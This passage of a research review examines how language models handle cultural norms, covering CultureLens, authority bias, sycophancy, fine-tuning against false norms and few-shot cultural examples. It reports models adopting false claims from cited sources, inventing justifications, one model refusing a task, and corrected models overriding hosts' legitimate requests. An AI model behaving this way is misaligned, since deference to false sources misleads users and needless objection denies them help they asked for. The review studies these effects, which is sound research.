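Each of the 9,261 scenarios, which cover 75 countries, comes with statements that the researchers can add to the prompt. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The country statement places the party in Indonesia. The true-norm statement is that people there don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, and the contradictory statement is that they do. The documented answer is to set the gift aside and open it later.

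For 3,495 scenarios there is also a statement about values, such as the importance of not offending others. This allows eight conditions: no extra information; the country, the value or the true norm alone; the country with the value, the true norm or the contradictory norm; and the country with both the value and the true norm.

The models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B) answered both by choosing between two options and by writing free text. Two model judges compared the free text with the documented norm, without seeing which statements the prompt contained. The judges agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time and were usually stricter when they disagreed, so the free-text scores may be somewhat low.

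| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| True norm, no country | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The table shows the share of free-text answers that matched the documented norm. All three models did worse when the prompt gave a contradictory norm than when it gave no information. When choosing between two options, they scored 29 to 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

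### The Anglophone default

Both the norms in the prompt and the model's default affect its answer. In CultureLens, the default fits English-speaking countries best. Arif and colleagues read 45 answers that had failed for other countries when the prompt named no country. Nearly all gave advice suited to a direct, punctual and egalitarian office where, for example, colleagues use first names and arriving fifteen minutes late is unprofessional. Naming the country cut the five English-speaking countries' lead over the rest from more than 20 points to 7–9, and adding the true norm cut it to 1–3.

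The models' activations suggest that their default is closest to the United States. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations just before the answer less than naming any of the other 74 countries did. Countries whose names changed the activations more also tended to gain more from being named (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). English-speaking countries differ in how close they are to the default. In Gemma, naming New Zealand changed the activations more than naming 30 other countries did.

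Other tests find a less consistent American default. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions that named no place, written in several languages. On average, models added American information to a correct local answer in 17.5 percent of responses and replaced the local answer with an American one in 6.5 percent. This pattern was largely absent on culturally grounded topics, where models instead favoured the most populous country where people speak the language. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), when no culture was named, models' metaphors were closest to American ones for some concepts and closer to another culture's for others. Since every CultureLens prompt was in English, the American default it found may partly be a default to the most populous country where English is the main language.

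The default also leads models to reject some true norms. When a norm from outside the five English-speaking countries differed from the model's default, models followed it only 61 to 67 percent of the time if the prompt didn't name the country, and 88 to 92 percent of the time if it did. For example, when told that most people point at things with their chin, Gemma responded that the question was a trick, but it accepted the norm once the prompt mentioned Samoa.

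### Following a false norm

A country's name can also make a false norm more credible. Given only the country, Llama's answer was that declining a second helping in Sweden is polite. After the prompt stated the opposite, its answer changed to impolite. When a norm in the prompt contradicted the model's earlier answer, Llama switched to true norms 85 percent of the time and to false ones 74 percent. Gemma switched 85 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. Only Qwen switched much less often to false norms (49 percent) than to true ones (85 percent).

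Following the false norm may not always be a mistake. The prompt states it as fact, right after the sentence that names the country, and a reader could take it as a rule of this party. Qwen often seems to have read it that way, which is closer to accepting a premise than to being misled. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, it attributed the norm to the prompt, and in 5 it also described the real custom.

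This defence works less well for Llama, which gave the false norm as the country's custom in 12 of 15 sampled answers. When it chose between options, it sometimes added a made-up reason, such as that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by asking 21 mostly larger models directly whether a statement about a norm was accurate. All the statements were wrong about the norm's scope, some because they attributed a custom to a neighbouring country and others because they presented a local custom as binding on everyone. One model systematically refused the task. The others accepted the mistake or gave further wrong guidance in 29 to 51 percent of cases. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5.5 wrote the statements and marked the answers, but the problem doesn't seem to be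 confined to small models or to prompts that a model could read as stipulations.

### Blocking the norm inside the model

A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a false norm may never have learned the right one. To separate these cases from those where the false norm overrides what the model learned, Arif and colleagues sorted the scenarios by whether the model had answered correctly when given the country but no norm. They then gave the model the false norm but stopped it from using the norm in its answer.

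They did this in two ways, attention knockout and norm erasure. Attention passes information from earlier words to later ones in a language model. Attention knockout cuts the connection from the words of the norm to the words of the answer, so the answer can't draw on the norm even though it remains in the prompt. Norm erasure leaves the connections alone and replaces the activations at the norm's words with the average of the activations for the situation text. The researchers used only erasure on Qwen, because most of its layers have no attention weights to block.

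The table shows how often the models resisted the false norm, meaning they still gave the documented answer. It covers 400 scenarios for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen.

| Scenarios and intervention | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone: no intervention | 25.5% | 17.6% | 53.3% |
| Right from the country alone: norm blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% | – |
| Right from the country alone: norm erased early | 84.7% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
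| Wrong from the country alone: no intervention | 7.3% | 7.0% | 27.1% |
| Wrong from the country alone: norm blocked in all layers | 13.9% | 25.8% | – |
| Wrong from the country alone: norm erased early | 27.3% | 30.5% | 22.9% |

Blocking the false norm raised Llama's score from 25.5 to 88.9 percent, which could not have happened if the norm had erased Llama's knowledge of a country. Blocking the norm helped little on scenarios that Llama had answered incorrectly when given only the country, because there was mostly no correct knowledge to restore. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models keep their knowledge while the stated norm overrides it.

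The conclusion is right, but the set-up makes this result almost inevitable. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase stored knowledge. These models pass information only from earlier words to later ones, and the false norm came after the country in the prompt, so the norm couldn't have changed how the model processed "Indonesia". Blocking the norm is therefore much like deleting it from the prompt, which should restore the model's original answer. Comparing the right answers without the norm to the wrong answers with it already shows most of what the intervention shows.

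The experiment also suggests that the override happens mostly in a few layers. Blocking the norm in 4 of Llama's 32 layers (12 to 15) produced 73 percent of the full effect, and blocking it in 6 of Gemma's 48 produced 86 percent. Blocking it in the same number of later layers did almost nothing. Erasing true norms at different depths showed that the models take them in at about the same layers as false ones, with no sign of an earlier stage that filters out false norms.

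In Llama, just eight attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, accounted for nearly all of the effect of those four layers. These heads may have a different role in other prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured stored knowledge switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

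The models' activations reflect some conflict between a false norm and the country. Arif and colleagues isolated the part of the activations that arises only when a norm and a country appear together, and found that it differs between true and false norms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this difference scored 0.73 at predicting whether Qwen would resist, but under 0.58 for Llama and Gemma. Qwen also resisted most often, so it may make some comparison that the other two hardly make.

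After controlling for several other factors, the odds of resisting the prompt were more than three times as high when a model knew the norm, meaning it had answered correctly from the country alone. But across the full benchmark, Llama and Gemma resisted in only about a quarter of the cases where they knew the norm, and Qwen in about half, so more cultural knowledge alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

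### Guides, hearsay and doubt

The same false norm affected answers very differently depending on how the prompt introduced it. These figures are again the share of answers that resisted it.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated plainly after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Attributed to "someone" | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
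| Stated plainly, with the country named afterwards | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| Stated plainly, then doubted by the user | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the prompt cited a guide, which is worrying for systems that retrieve web pages and present them as sources. The effect of sentence order is harder to justify, since moving a sentence gives no evidence about whether it is true.

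Llama and Gemma resisted false norms less often when the prompt named the country. Llama's resistance fell from 28 to 18 percent and Gemma's from 26 to 17 percent, while Qwen's hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that a country's name makes an unfamiliar norm easier to accept. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar effect of plausibility in more general tasks, where models relied more on stored knowledge when the conflicting text was less plausible.

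Arif and colleagues say that a single expression of doubt restores much of what the model knows, but this can't fully explain Qwen's results. When the user expressed doubt, Qwen resisted 91 percent of the false norms, although it answers only about 75 percent of questions correctly when given only the country. The sentence "I am not sure this is right" probably works as a hint. If the user doubts that people open gifts at once, the obvious alternative is that they wait, and a model can give that answer without knowing anything about Indonesia. The researchers tested doubt only on false norms, so nobody knows how many true norms the same sentence would make the models reject.

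Stronger models show the same deference to sources on questions of fact. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. The note overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the endorsed answer no more often than it would have without the note, so the weakness is avoidable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, also followed false claims from apparently credible sources far more often than the user's own false beliefs. A source's influence grew with its stated record of accuracy.

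Deferring to a reliable source is usually sensible. A model trained on little text about Samoa, for example, should follow a good guide over its own default. In CultureLens, however, the models deferred almost completely to the guide even when they had the right answer.

### Training models to resist

Arif and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. They set aside eight countries (Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan and Russia) and trained models on 5,984 scenarios from the other 67, about 90 per country. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had access to the documented norm, wrote the target answers. One version of each model was trained with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts that gave only the country. The other was also trained on prompts with values, true norms and contradictory norms, with target answers that corrected the contradictory norms.

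The tests used new scenarios, 1,675 from the 67 "seen" countries and 1,122 from the eight "unseen" ones.

| Model and training | Country only, seen | Country only, unseen | True norm, unseen | Contradictory norm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 58.6% | 60.2% | 91.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama, plain SFT | 70.4% | 67.0% | 99.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama, SFT with corrections | 70.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
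| Gemma, untrained | 63.9% | 62.5% | 93.8% | 15.7% |
| Gemma, plain SFT | 73.9% | 70.5% | 99.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma, SFT with corrections | 71.5% | 70.4% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 73.7% | 73.7% | 95.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen, plain SFT | 78.2% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen, SFT with corrections | 76.8% | 74.4% | 88.8% | 93.4% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning made the models better at answering when given the country, but much more likely to follow false norms stated in the prompt. One likely reason is that the target answers always state a local expectation and then apply it. When the prompt contains an expectation, the trained model applies it, whether it is true or false.

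Adding the corrections raised resistance to between 86 and 93 percent on countries the models had never trained on. This large effect can't all come from knowledge of the countries' norms, because Llama answered only 68 percent of questions about unseen countries correctly from the country alone, but 86 percent when the prompt contained a false norm. The false norm seems to help the model find the answer, as the user's doubt did. Each false norm is the opposite of the documented one, so a model that identifies the false norm as wrong only has to reverse it.

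A model can also sometimes reject a false norm without being told the country. When the country was removed from the prompt, the Llama trained on corrections still resisted 80 percent of false norms and followed 80 percent of true ones. It may have learned which kinds of norm are plausible anywhere, or it may have learned to recognize patterns in the wording of the false norms, which a language model wrote. Arif and colleagues don't report whether a simple classifier could separate true from false norms by their wording alone. If it could, the model might resist far fewer mistakes written by people.

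### The gain on unseen countries

When the models were given only the country, plain SFT raised Llama's score by 11.8 points on countries seen in training and 6.8 on unseen ones. Gemma gained 10.0 and 8.0 points, and Qwen 4.5 and 3.6. The gain on unseen countries was therefore more than half the gain on seen ones for Llama, and about four fifths for the other two models. For Gemma and Qwen, the difference between the two gains is small enough to be sampling error.

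The training included no Japanese examples, so the models can't have learned Japanese norms directly from it. They may have learned to apply norms from similar countries, or to express knowledge they already had. But another result for Llama suggests that its improvement depended little on knowing the country. When the prompt named no country, plain SFT raised its score from 43 to 65 percent, a larger gain than on either set of named countries. Across all the test scenarios, naming the country added about 16 points before training and only about 4 afterwards.

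So Llama seems mainly to have learned a better default answer. Many Cultural Atlas profiles describe respect for elders, indirect criticism and generous hospitality, so a model that tends to recommend these will do better on most of the countries, including the eight unseen ones. Llama may also have learned to give one recommendation instead of a list, which the judges often marked as only partly right. Neither change requires new knowledge about any country, and the default will still fail where the local custom is unusual.

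The extra 5 points that Llama gained on seen countries are the best evidence here that examples from a country teach something about that country. The figure is uncertain, though, because some scenarios in the benchmark share a norm, and the description of the split doesn't mention keeping those scenarios on the same side. A few of the "new" test questions may therefore have tested norms that also appeared in training.

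When the prompt gave only the country, no version of any model scored above 79 percent. After plain SFT, the same models scored over 99 percent when the prompt stated the true norm, so they could apply a norm once they had it. They lacked either the norm itself or the ability to retrieve it, and 90 examples per country did not fix that. The true highest score is probably somewhat above 79 percent, because human annotators accepted more answers than the judges did.

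### The cost of resistance

A model that learns to correct false claims may also start to correct people who are right. When the prompt contained a true norm, models trained on corrections scored 6 to 7 points lower on unseen countries than untrained models did. The share of answers that failed despite the true norm roughly doubled, from 5–9 percent to 11–15 percent.

The harm was much greater for personal requests. Arif and colleagues rewrote the false norms as wishes of someone in the scenario, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. It is considerate to do as the host asks, whatever the custom. Llama recommended this in 75 percent of answers before training on corrections, but in only 26 percent afterward. Gemma fell from 84 to 36 percent and Qwen from 84 to 21 percent. The models had apparently learned to object to any departure from the custom, even when the prompt made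 no claim about the culture.

Adding 4,491 examples of requests to Llama's training data raised the figure to 100 percent. It lowered resistance to false norms by only about 3 points when the prompt named the country, but from 80 to 67 percent when it did not. All the requests were genuine and similar in form, so a model could have learned to recognise the pattern.

The benchmark doesn't test prompts in which a user accurately describes a custom of their own family, region or minority that differs from the national norm, a case between a false claim and a request. Training on corrections would tend to make a model tell such users that they are wrong about their own lives. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges this risk.

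Such users may be common. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between following a norm and following a personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. The researchers also tested five small open models and GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the models favoured the norm more strongly in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western or Latin American ones. If a model with this tendency then learns to correct its users, it could be especially likely to favour the norm over what people from those regions tell it.

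Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user, shows the same trade-off. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models trained against sycophancy with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accepted only 27 to 47 percent of users' valid corrections. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 percent against 78), but it also adopted far fewer suggestions from credible sources (27 percent against 98), including ones that would have corrected its mistakes.

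Models seem to rely on some of the same neurons and attention heads when they yield to unsupported pressure and when they accept real evidence, according to *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). When Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models, the models also made less use of credible sources.

However, following a source and agreeing with a user overlap only partly. Kumar and Chopra found separate directions for the two in the activations of three open models. Removing the source direction reduced compliance with false sources by 65 to 80 points, while removing the user direction had a far smaller effect. Training a model to question claims from users may therefore leave it open to false claims from sources, and vice versa. The corrections in CultureLens taught models to question plain statements. Arif and colleagues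 didn't test whether the trained models would also question a false norm presented in a guide to local customs, the form that untrained models accepted most often.

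## How much can a dozen examples in the prompt teach?

Stating a norm in the prompt tells a model what people in a country do. A demonstration is less direct, because it gives the right answer to one question and the model then has to answer a different one. If a dozen demonstrations raise a model's score, they may have taught it norms that it lacked, shown it what kind of answer the test requires, or brought out knowledge it already had about a part of the world. The last of these is usually called elicitation.

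The difference matters to anyone adapting a model to a new country. Writing twelve examples takes an afternoon, but if examples only bring out what the model already knows, they won't help with norms it never learned.

If demonstrations teach norms, examples from the country being tested should help more than examples from elsewhere, a hundred should help much more than a dozen, and the gains should appear whatever form the answer has to take. If demonstrations instead draw out norms the model has already learned, examples from almost anywhere should work, the gains should level off early, and a different prompt might produce the same score with no examples. The gains should also be largest where models have already learned the most.

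### Twelve examples from one Arab country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples from one Arab country help a model with the others. It used ArabCulture, a set of questions from *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025). Two native speakers from each of 13 countries were hired to write the 3,482 questions in Modern Standard Arabic, on 12 topics including food, weddings, idioms and death. Each question has an opening sentence and three plausible continuations, only one of which fits the country's culture. In an Algerian question, a mother wants to cook something sweet as a good omen after a success, and in the three continuations she prepares date cookies, prepares drinks or kneads *khfaf*. The other writer from the same country then answered each question, and the team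 dropped any that this writer got wrong.

Many of the right answers also hold in other Arab countries. Sadallah and colleagues report that 46 percent of the questions are specific to one country, though their figures for individual countries work out to about 36 percent overall. The share is 6 percent for Jordan and 76 percent for Yemen.

Almheiri and colleagues gave each model 12 demonstrations from one country, one per topic, and tested it on held-out questions from all 13 countries. They repeated this with each country as the source. The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are general multilingual models, while ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B were built for Arabic.

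They scored answers in two ways. In multiple choice, the prompt lists the continuations as A, B and C, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. In completion, which uses no letters, the model computes the probability of each continuation after the opening sentence, and the most probable one counts as its answer.

### How DITTO works

The demonstrations either went into the prompt (in-context learning) or served as training data for a method called DITTO. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed DITTO to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten samples. That is too few for ordinary DPO, which needs many pairs of better and worse answers. DITTO makes the pairs itself, by assuming that a demonstration is better than anything the model writes:

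1. Train the model briefly on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning.
2. Have the model write several answers of its own to the prompt of each demonstration.
3. Form pairs of answers. In 70 percent of them, a demonstration beats one of the model's latest answers. In 20 percent, a demonstration beats an answer from an earlier round. In the last 10 percent, a later answer of the model beats an earlier one.
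4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2.

The pairs follow from a single ranking, with the demonstrations at the top and the model's oldest answers at the bottom:

demonstrations ≥ latest answers ≥ … ≥ first answers

Almheiri and colleagues had the model write ten answers per demonstration, so 12 demonstrations produced 120 answers to train against in each round. They trained for 40 steps and generated new answers every ten steps.

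DITTO assumes that a demonstration is always better than the model's own output. That is safe for writing style, since nobody writes more like a person than that person does, but less safe for questions with a right answer. If the model gives the right answer but adds an explanation, DITTO still treats its output as worse than the demonstration and trains the model away from it. DITTO could therefore teach a model the form of the demonstrations very quickly, whether or not the model learns any norms from them.

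### Large gains on one test, small gains on the other

The table shows accuracy without demonstrations and the average change, in percentage points, over all 13 source countries.

| Model | Multiple choice, start | In prompt | DITTO | Completion, start | In prompt | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | +17.7 | +17.6 | 32.9% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.6% | +3.6 | +22.8 | 32.5% | +3.2 | +0.7 |
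| ALLaM-7B | 69.9% | −14.9 | +0.1 | 36.4% | +3.5 | −1.3 |
| SILMA-9B | 70.8% | +0.5 | +1.1 | 32.4% | +1.2 | +0.5 |

Almheiri and colleagues report that 12 examples from one country improve the multilingual models' performance on other countries by 10 percent on average. That figure combines different results for multiple choice and completion. For Qwen and Gemma, the changes in the paper's table average about 15 points on multiple choice and under 2 on completion. These averages also include the source country's own questions.

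The Arabic models, ALLaM and SILMA, gained almost nothing on multiple choice, although they started at about 70 percent and had room to improve. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 89 to 90 percent on ArabCulture without any examples in the prompt. If 12 examples taught Arab norms, ALLaM and SILMA should have learned some of the norms they were missing.

Completion is a poor measure of what models know, even though it doesn't require them to learn to answer with a letter. In Sadallah and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 80 percent on multiple choice and 40 percent on completion, and no open model exceeded 45 percent on completion. The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are, as well as on whether it fits the culture. A small gain on completion is therefore weak evidence that a model learned nothing.

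### Where Gemma's 23 points came from

Gemma's gain with DITTO is the largest in the study, but most of it probably has little to do with culture. Without examples, Gemma scored 34.6 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. With DITTO, it averaged 57 percent. Sadallah and colleagues had earlier tested the same version of Gemma on the same questions with a different set-up, and it scored 55 to 59 percent without examples, depending on how much the prompt said about the location. So DITTO raised Gemma's average to a level it had already reached without examples. The other three models started within about 4 points of their scores in the earlier study.

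Gemma may have been answering nearly every question with the same letter. Several other models in Sadallah and colleagues' tests scored exactly 34.3 percent whether or not the prompt named the region or country, as they would if they always chose one letter. Gemma showed signs of the same behaviour with in-context learning. When the prompt included 12 Lebanese or Libyan demonstrations, its score stayed exactly the same in at least nine of the 13 countries. If the demonstrations had changed how Gemma answered the couple of hundred questions for each country, its score should have moved by at least one question in most countries.

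The gains were also largest for the country on which other models scored highest. Averaged over all the sources, DITTO raised Gemma's score by 33 points on Jordanian questions, 14 on Tunisian ones and 11 on Lebanese ones. GPT-4o and the two best open models in the earlier study were strongest on Jordan and weakest on Tunisia and Lebanon. This is the pattern to expect if Gemma had already learned much of the same information and DITTO helped it use that information.

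Format can't explain the whole gain. With 12 Jordanian demonstrations, Gemma reached 68 percent, about 10 points above its best score in the earlier study. The examples may have brought out more of what Gemma already knew than the earlier prompt did, or they may have taught it something new. Qwen's result is also harder to explain by format, because Qwen started at 52 percent and so wasn't just repeating one letter.

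### Examples from the wrong country

For Qwen, it hardly mattered which country the examples came from. Almheiri and colleagues give results for every pair of source and target countries. On multiple choice, Qwen gained 17.9 points when the examples in the prompt came from the tested country and 17.6 when they came from one of the other 12. With DITTO, the gains were 17.7 and 17.6. Almheiri and colleagues take such gains across countries as a sign that the models develop a broader understanding of Arab culture, but the figures would look the same if the examples taught nothing about any country.

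Their further experiment makes the cultural explanation harder to defend. They replaced the Arab demonstrations with 12 from Aceh or Papua, at opposite ends of Indonesia, or from the United States. The table shows accuracy on the Arab multiple-choice questions.

| Source of the examples | Qwen, in prompt | Qwen, DITTO | ALLaM, in prompt | ALLaM, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
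| Arab countries, average | 69.3% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 73.3% |

American examples did about as well as Arab ones for Qwen and better for ALLaM. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that cultural common sense transfers even between distant cultures, and point out that 7 of the 12 American examples don't conflict with Arab values or aren't specific to the United States. But an American example seems unlikely to teach a model what an Algerian mother cooks for good luck. A simpler explanation is that all these examples teach the model to choose the option that fits a culture and answer with its letter. The study didn't test this with a control, such as twelve multiple-choice questions about arithmetic or geography in the same layout.

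Several other results support the same conclusion. With DITTO, twelve examples about food alone raised Gemma's overall score by 27.7 points, more than examples spread over all the topics did. Across models and methods, the average correlation between a gain and the cultural similarity of the two countries ranged only from −0.27 to 0.33, although it was positive on multiple choice for both multilingual models. Geographical distance mattered even less. After Qwen was trained on Emirati examples, its scores rose for all 13 countries. Yet a probe of the model's activations improved mainly at recognising Emirati questions, and hardly at all for the other countries tested.

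The completion results are the best evidence that the content of the examples matters. Home examples in the prompt helped more than foreign ones in all four models. In Qwen, Gemma and ALLaM, home examples raised scores by roughly 5 points and foreign ones by 3. In SILMA, the gains were roughly 2 points and 1. Arab examples also did better than Indonesian and American ones on completion, by 1 to 2 points.

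This advantage may not come from learned norms. Only two people wrote the questions for each country, so home examples share phrasing with the test questions, which affects the probability a model gives to a continuation. Almheiri and colleagues' sample prompt leaves the location blank, so home examples may also hint at which country the question is about. A model that recognises a Sudanese setting can then use what it learned about Sudan in training. Even if learned norms explain the whole advantage, it is only a couple of points.

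### When more examples stop helping

Before the main experiment, Almheiri and colleagues compared four methods with 2 to 12 Emirati examples, using Qwen and ALLaM. DITTO did best on multiple choice and in-context learning did best on completion, ahead of supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO. They later trained Qwen with DITTO on 100 random examples per country instead of 12. Average accuracy on multiple choice was 70.7 percent with 100 examples and 69.2 percent with 12. On completion, accuracy with 100 examples was 31.8 percent, slightly below the model's score without training. The two sets of test questions differ, so small differences mean little, but the gain from eight times as many examples was clearly far less than eightfold.

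The larger sets did make the source country matter even less. The variance of the multiple-choice scores across source countries fell from 1.13 to 0.48. Almheiri and colleagues therefore recommend using more examples to guard against unlucky choices.

DITTO's gains also levelled off early in the task Shaikh and colleagues built it for. They trained Mistral-7B to imitate individual authors and had GPT-4 judge which text sounded more like the author. DITTO's win rate was 12 percent higher with three writing samples than with one, and 15 percent higher with seven than with one.

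Something similar happens when examples teach a model to behave like an assistant. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) put demonstrations of helpful answers into the prompts of models that had only been pretrained. The answers stopped improving after 10 to 30 demonstrations. They contrast this with earlier findings that many examples clearly help with translation, summarisation and classification. They connect their question to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and later training only makes them easier to use.

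They also tested which part of a demonstration improves the score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 out of 10 without demonstrations and 6.95 with three. Showing it the three answers without their questions gave 6.83, so the style of the answers accounted for most of the benefit. Attaching each answer to the wrong question lowered the score to 5.69. In classification and multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, Min and colleagues had found in 2022 that random answers in the demonstrations did little harm. Nobody shuffled the answers in the ArabCulture demonstrations. If Qwen had still gained 17 points from wrong answers, the case for cultural transfer would be very weak.

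These studies don't show what hundreds of cultural examples in one prompt would do. Almheiri and colleagues used their 100 examples only for training, not in a prompt. Current models can fit far more than 12 examples in their context windows, and a long prompt might teach them a good deal if cultural questions behave like translation.

### Five answers from a values survey

Sometimes the examples in a prompt contain evidence about the question itself. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) turned the World Values Survey into 237 fill-in-the-blank statements, such as "Religion is _ to me", and had models choose between two answers for each. Before each question, they placed five completed statements that gave the majority's answers in the target country. They tested five models that are now old, ranging from Mistral-7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

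With English prompts and American answers, Llama-3-8B was at least sometimes wrong on 117 of the statements. The five examples made it agree with the majority more often on 73 percent of these and less often on 18 percent. Across models and languages, the share that improved ranged from 49 to 76 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they leave out statements the model always got right, where examples could only make its answers worse.

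Examples worked better when they resembled the question. In one case, the examples included answers disagreeing that men make better political leaders or business executives than women. The model then disagreed that women are less corrupt than men, and its explanation was that the earlier answers rejected generalisations about gender. It inferred this answer from the examples, using associations between opinions that it had already learned, so it didn't need to have stored what Americans think about women and corruption. Choenni and Shutova say that the method depends on the model already having such associations.

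The examples therefore both teach the model and elicit what it already knows. The survey answers are new information about the country, while the links between them come from pretraining. This probably works better for values than for manners, since opinions on gender form a pattern, whereas knowing how Algerians celebrate doesn't help much in predicting how they greet each other. Results on ArabCulture partly support this. Averaged over the four models, DITTO's gains were 6.0 points for family relationships but only 4.2 for food and 3.0 for idioms, and knowing what an idiom means is almost entirely recall. In a few cases the model seems to have copied a superficial pattern, agreeing because the earlier answers agreed.

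### Stating the rule instead

A prompt can also state the general rule behind the examples. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) compared the two approaches in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, using the World Values Survey for 18 countries. They tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write out their reasoning before answering.

For each country and topic, they took five survey questions and their most common answers. In one condition, these went into the prompt as examples. In another, the model turned each answer into a sentence about the country's norms and then summarised the five sentences, and both the sentences and the summary went into the prompt as rules. In a third, the model wrote rules from the topic and country names alone, without any survey data. Most of the "norms" state common beliefs, such as that Americans hold core religious beliefs, so they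 are closer to values than to rules of conduct.

The score is 100 when the model always gives the majority's answer, and it falls as the model's answers get further from the majority's on the survey's answer scales.

| What the prompt contained | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 61.2 | 64.1 | 65.6 |
| Survey examples | 60.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 |
| Rules written from memory | 61.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
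| Rules written from the survey | 61.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

All three models scored 1 to 4 points higher with rules drawn from the survey examples than with the examples themselves, which lowered the scores of the two smaller models. This may be because a rule makes explicit which part of an example matters, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the answer. Rules based on the full ranking of survey answers did worse than rules based on the top answer alone.

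The rules written from memory help separate elicitation from teaching, because all their content came from the model. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they added 0.8 points, which must have come from elicitation. Adding the survey data raised the score another 1.8 points, which is better evidence that the prompt taught something. For the smallest model, the rules from memory added nothing.

These gains are tiny compared with those Arif and colleagues' models made when the prompt stated the true norm. This is because the stated norm decided the question, whereas a summary of five answers about religion rarely determines the answer to a sixth question. General advice may add even less. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a list of rules about being helpful, honest and harmless made hardly any difference once the prompt contained examples.

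Supplying facts that are only related to a question also gives mixed results. Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o write five facts about the country and topic of each ArabCulture question and added them to the prompts of six models with at most 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose for most of the Qwen and Llama models, stayed the same for Gemma-2-2B and fell for the smallest Qwen model.

Fine-grained norms are harder to convey with a handful of examples. The rule that a Turkish guest declines the first offer of tea and accepts once the host insists fits in one sentence. But an example in which a guest accepts tea is also consistent with guests always accepting. The model needs at least one more example, in which the guest declines a first offer, to learn that the stage of the exchange matters. It needs others to learn whether the host's age or the setting changes anything. Almheiri and colleagues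 acknowledge that norms can depend on context in ways that a small set of examples doesn't capture, and that a larger set and supervised fine-tuning may be necessary where a model has to memorise the details.

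## Which norms need training rather than a few examples?

The Persian custom of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, resembles the Turkish one but applies to much more than tea. An Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreign passenger might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof and insist on paying. The custom also governs restaurant bills, gifts, compliments and who takes the better chair, so a dozen examples can cover only part of it.

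In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) built TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios, to test how well models handle taarof. They collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references, including the Cultural Atlas, and wrote 150 scenarios by hand. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the results.

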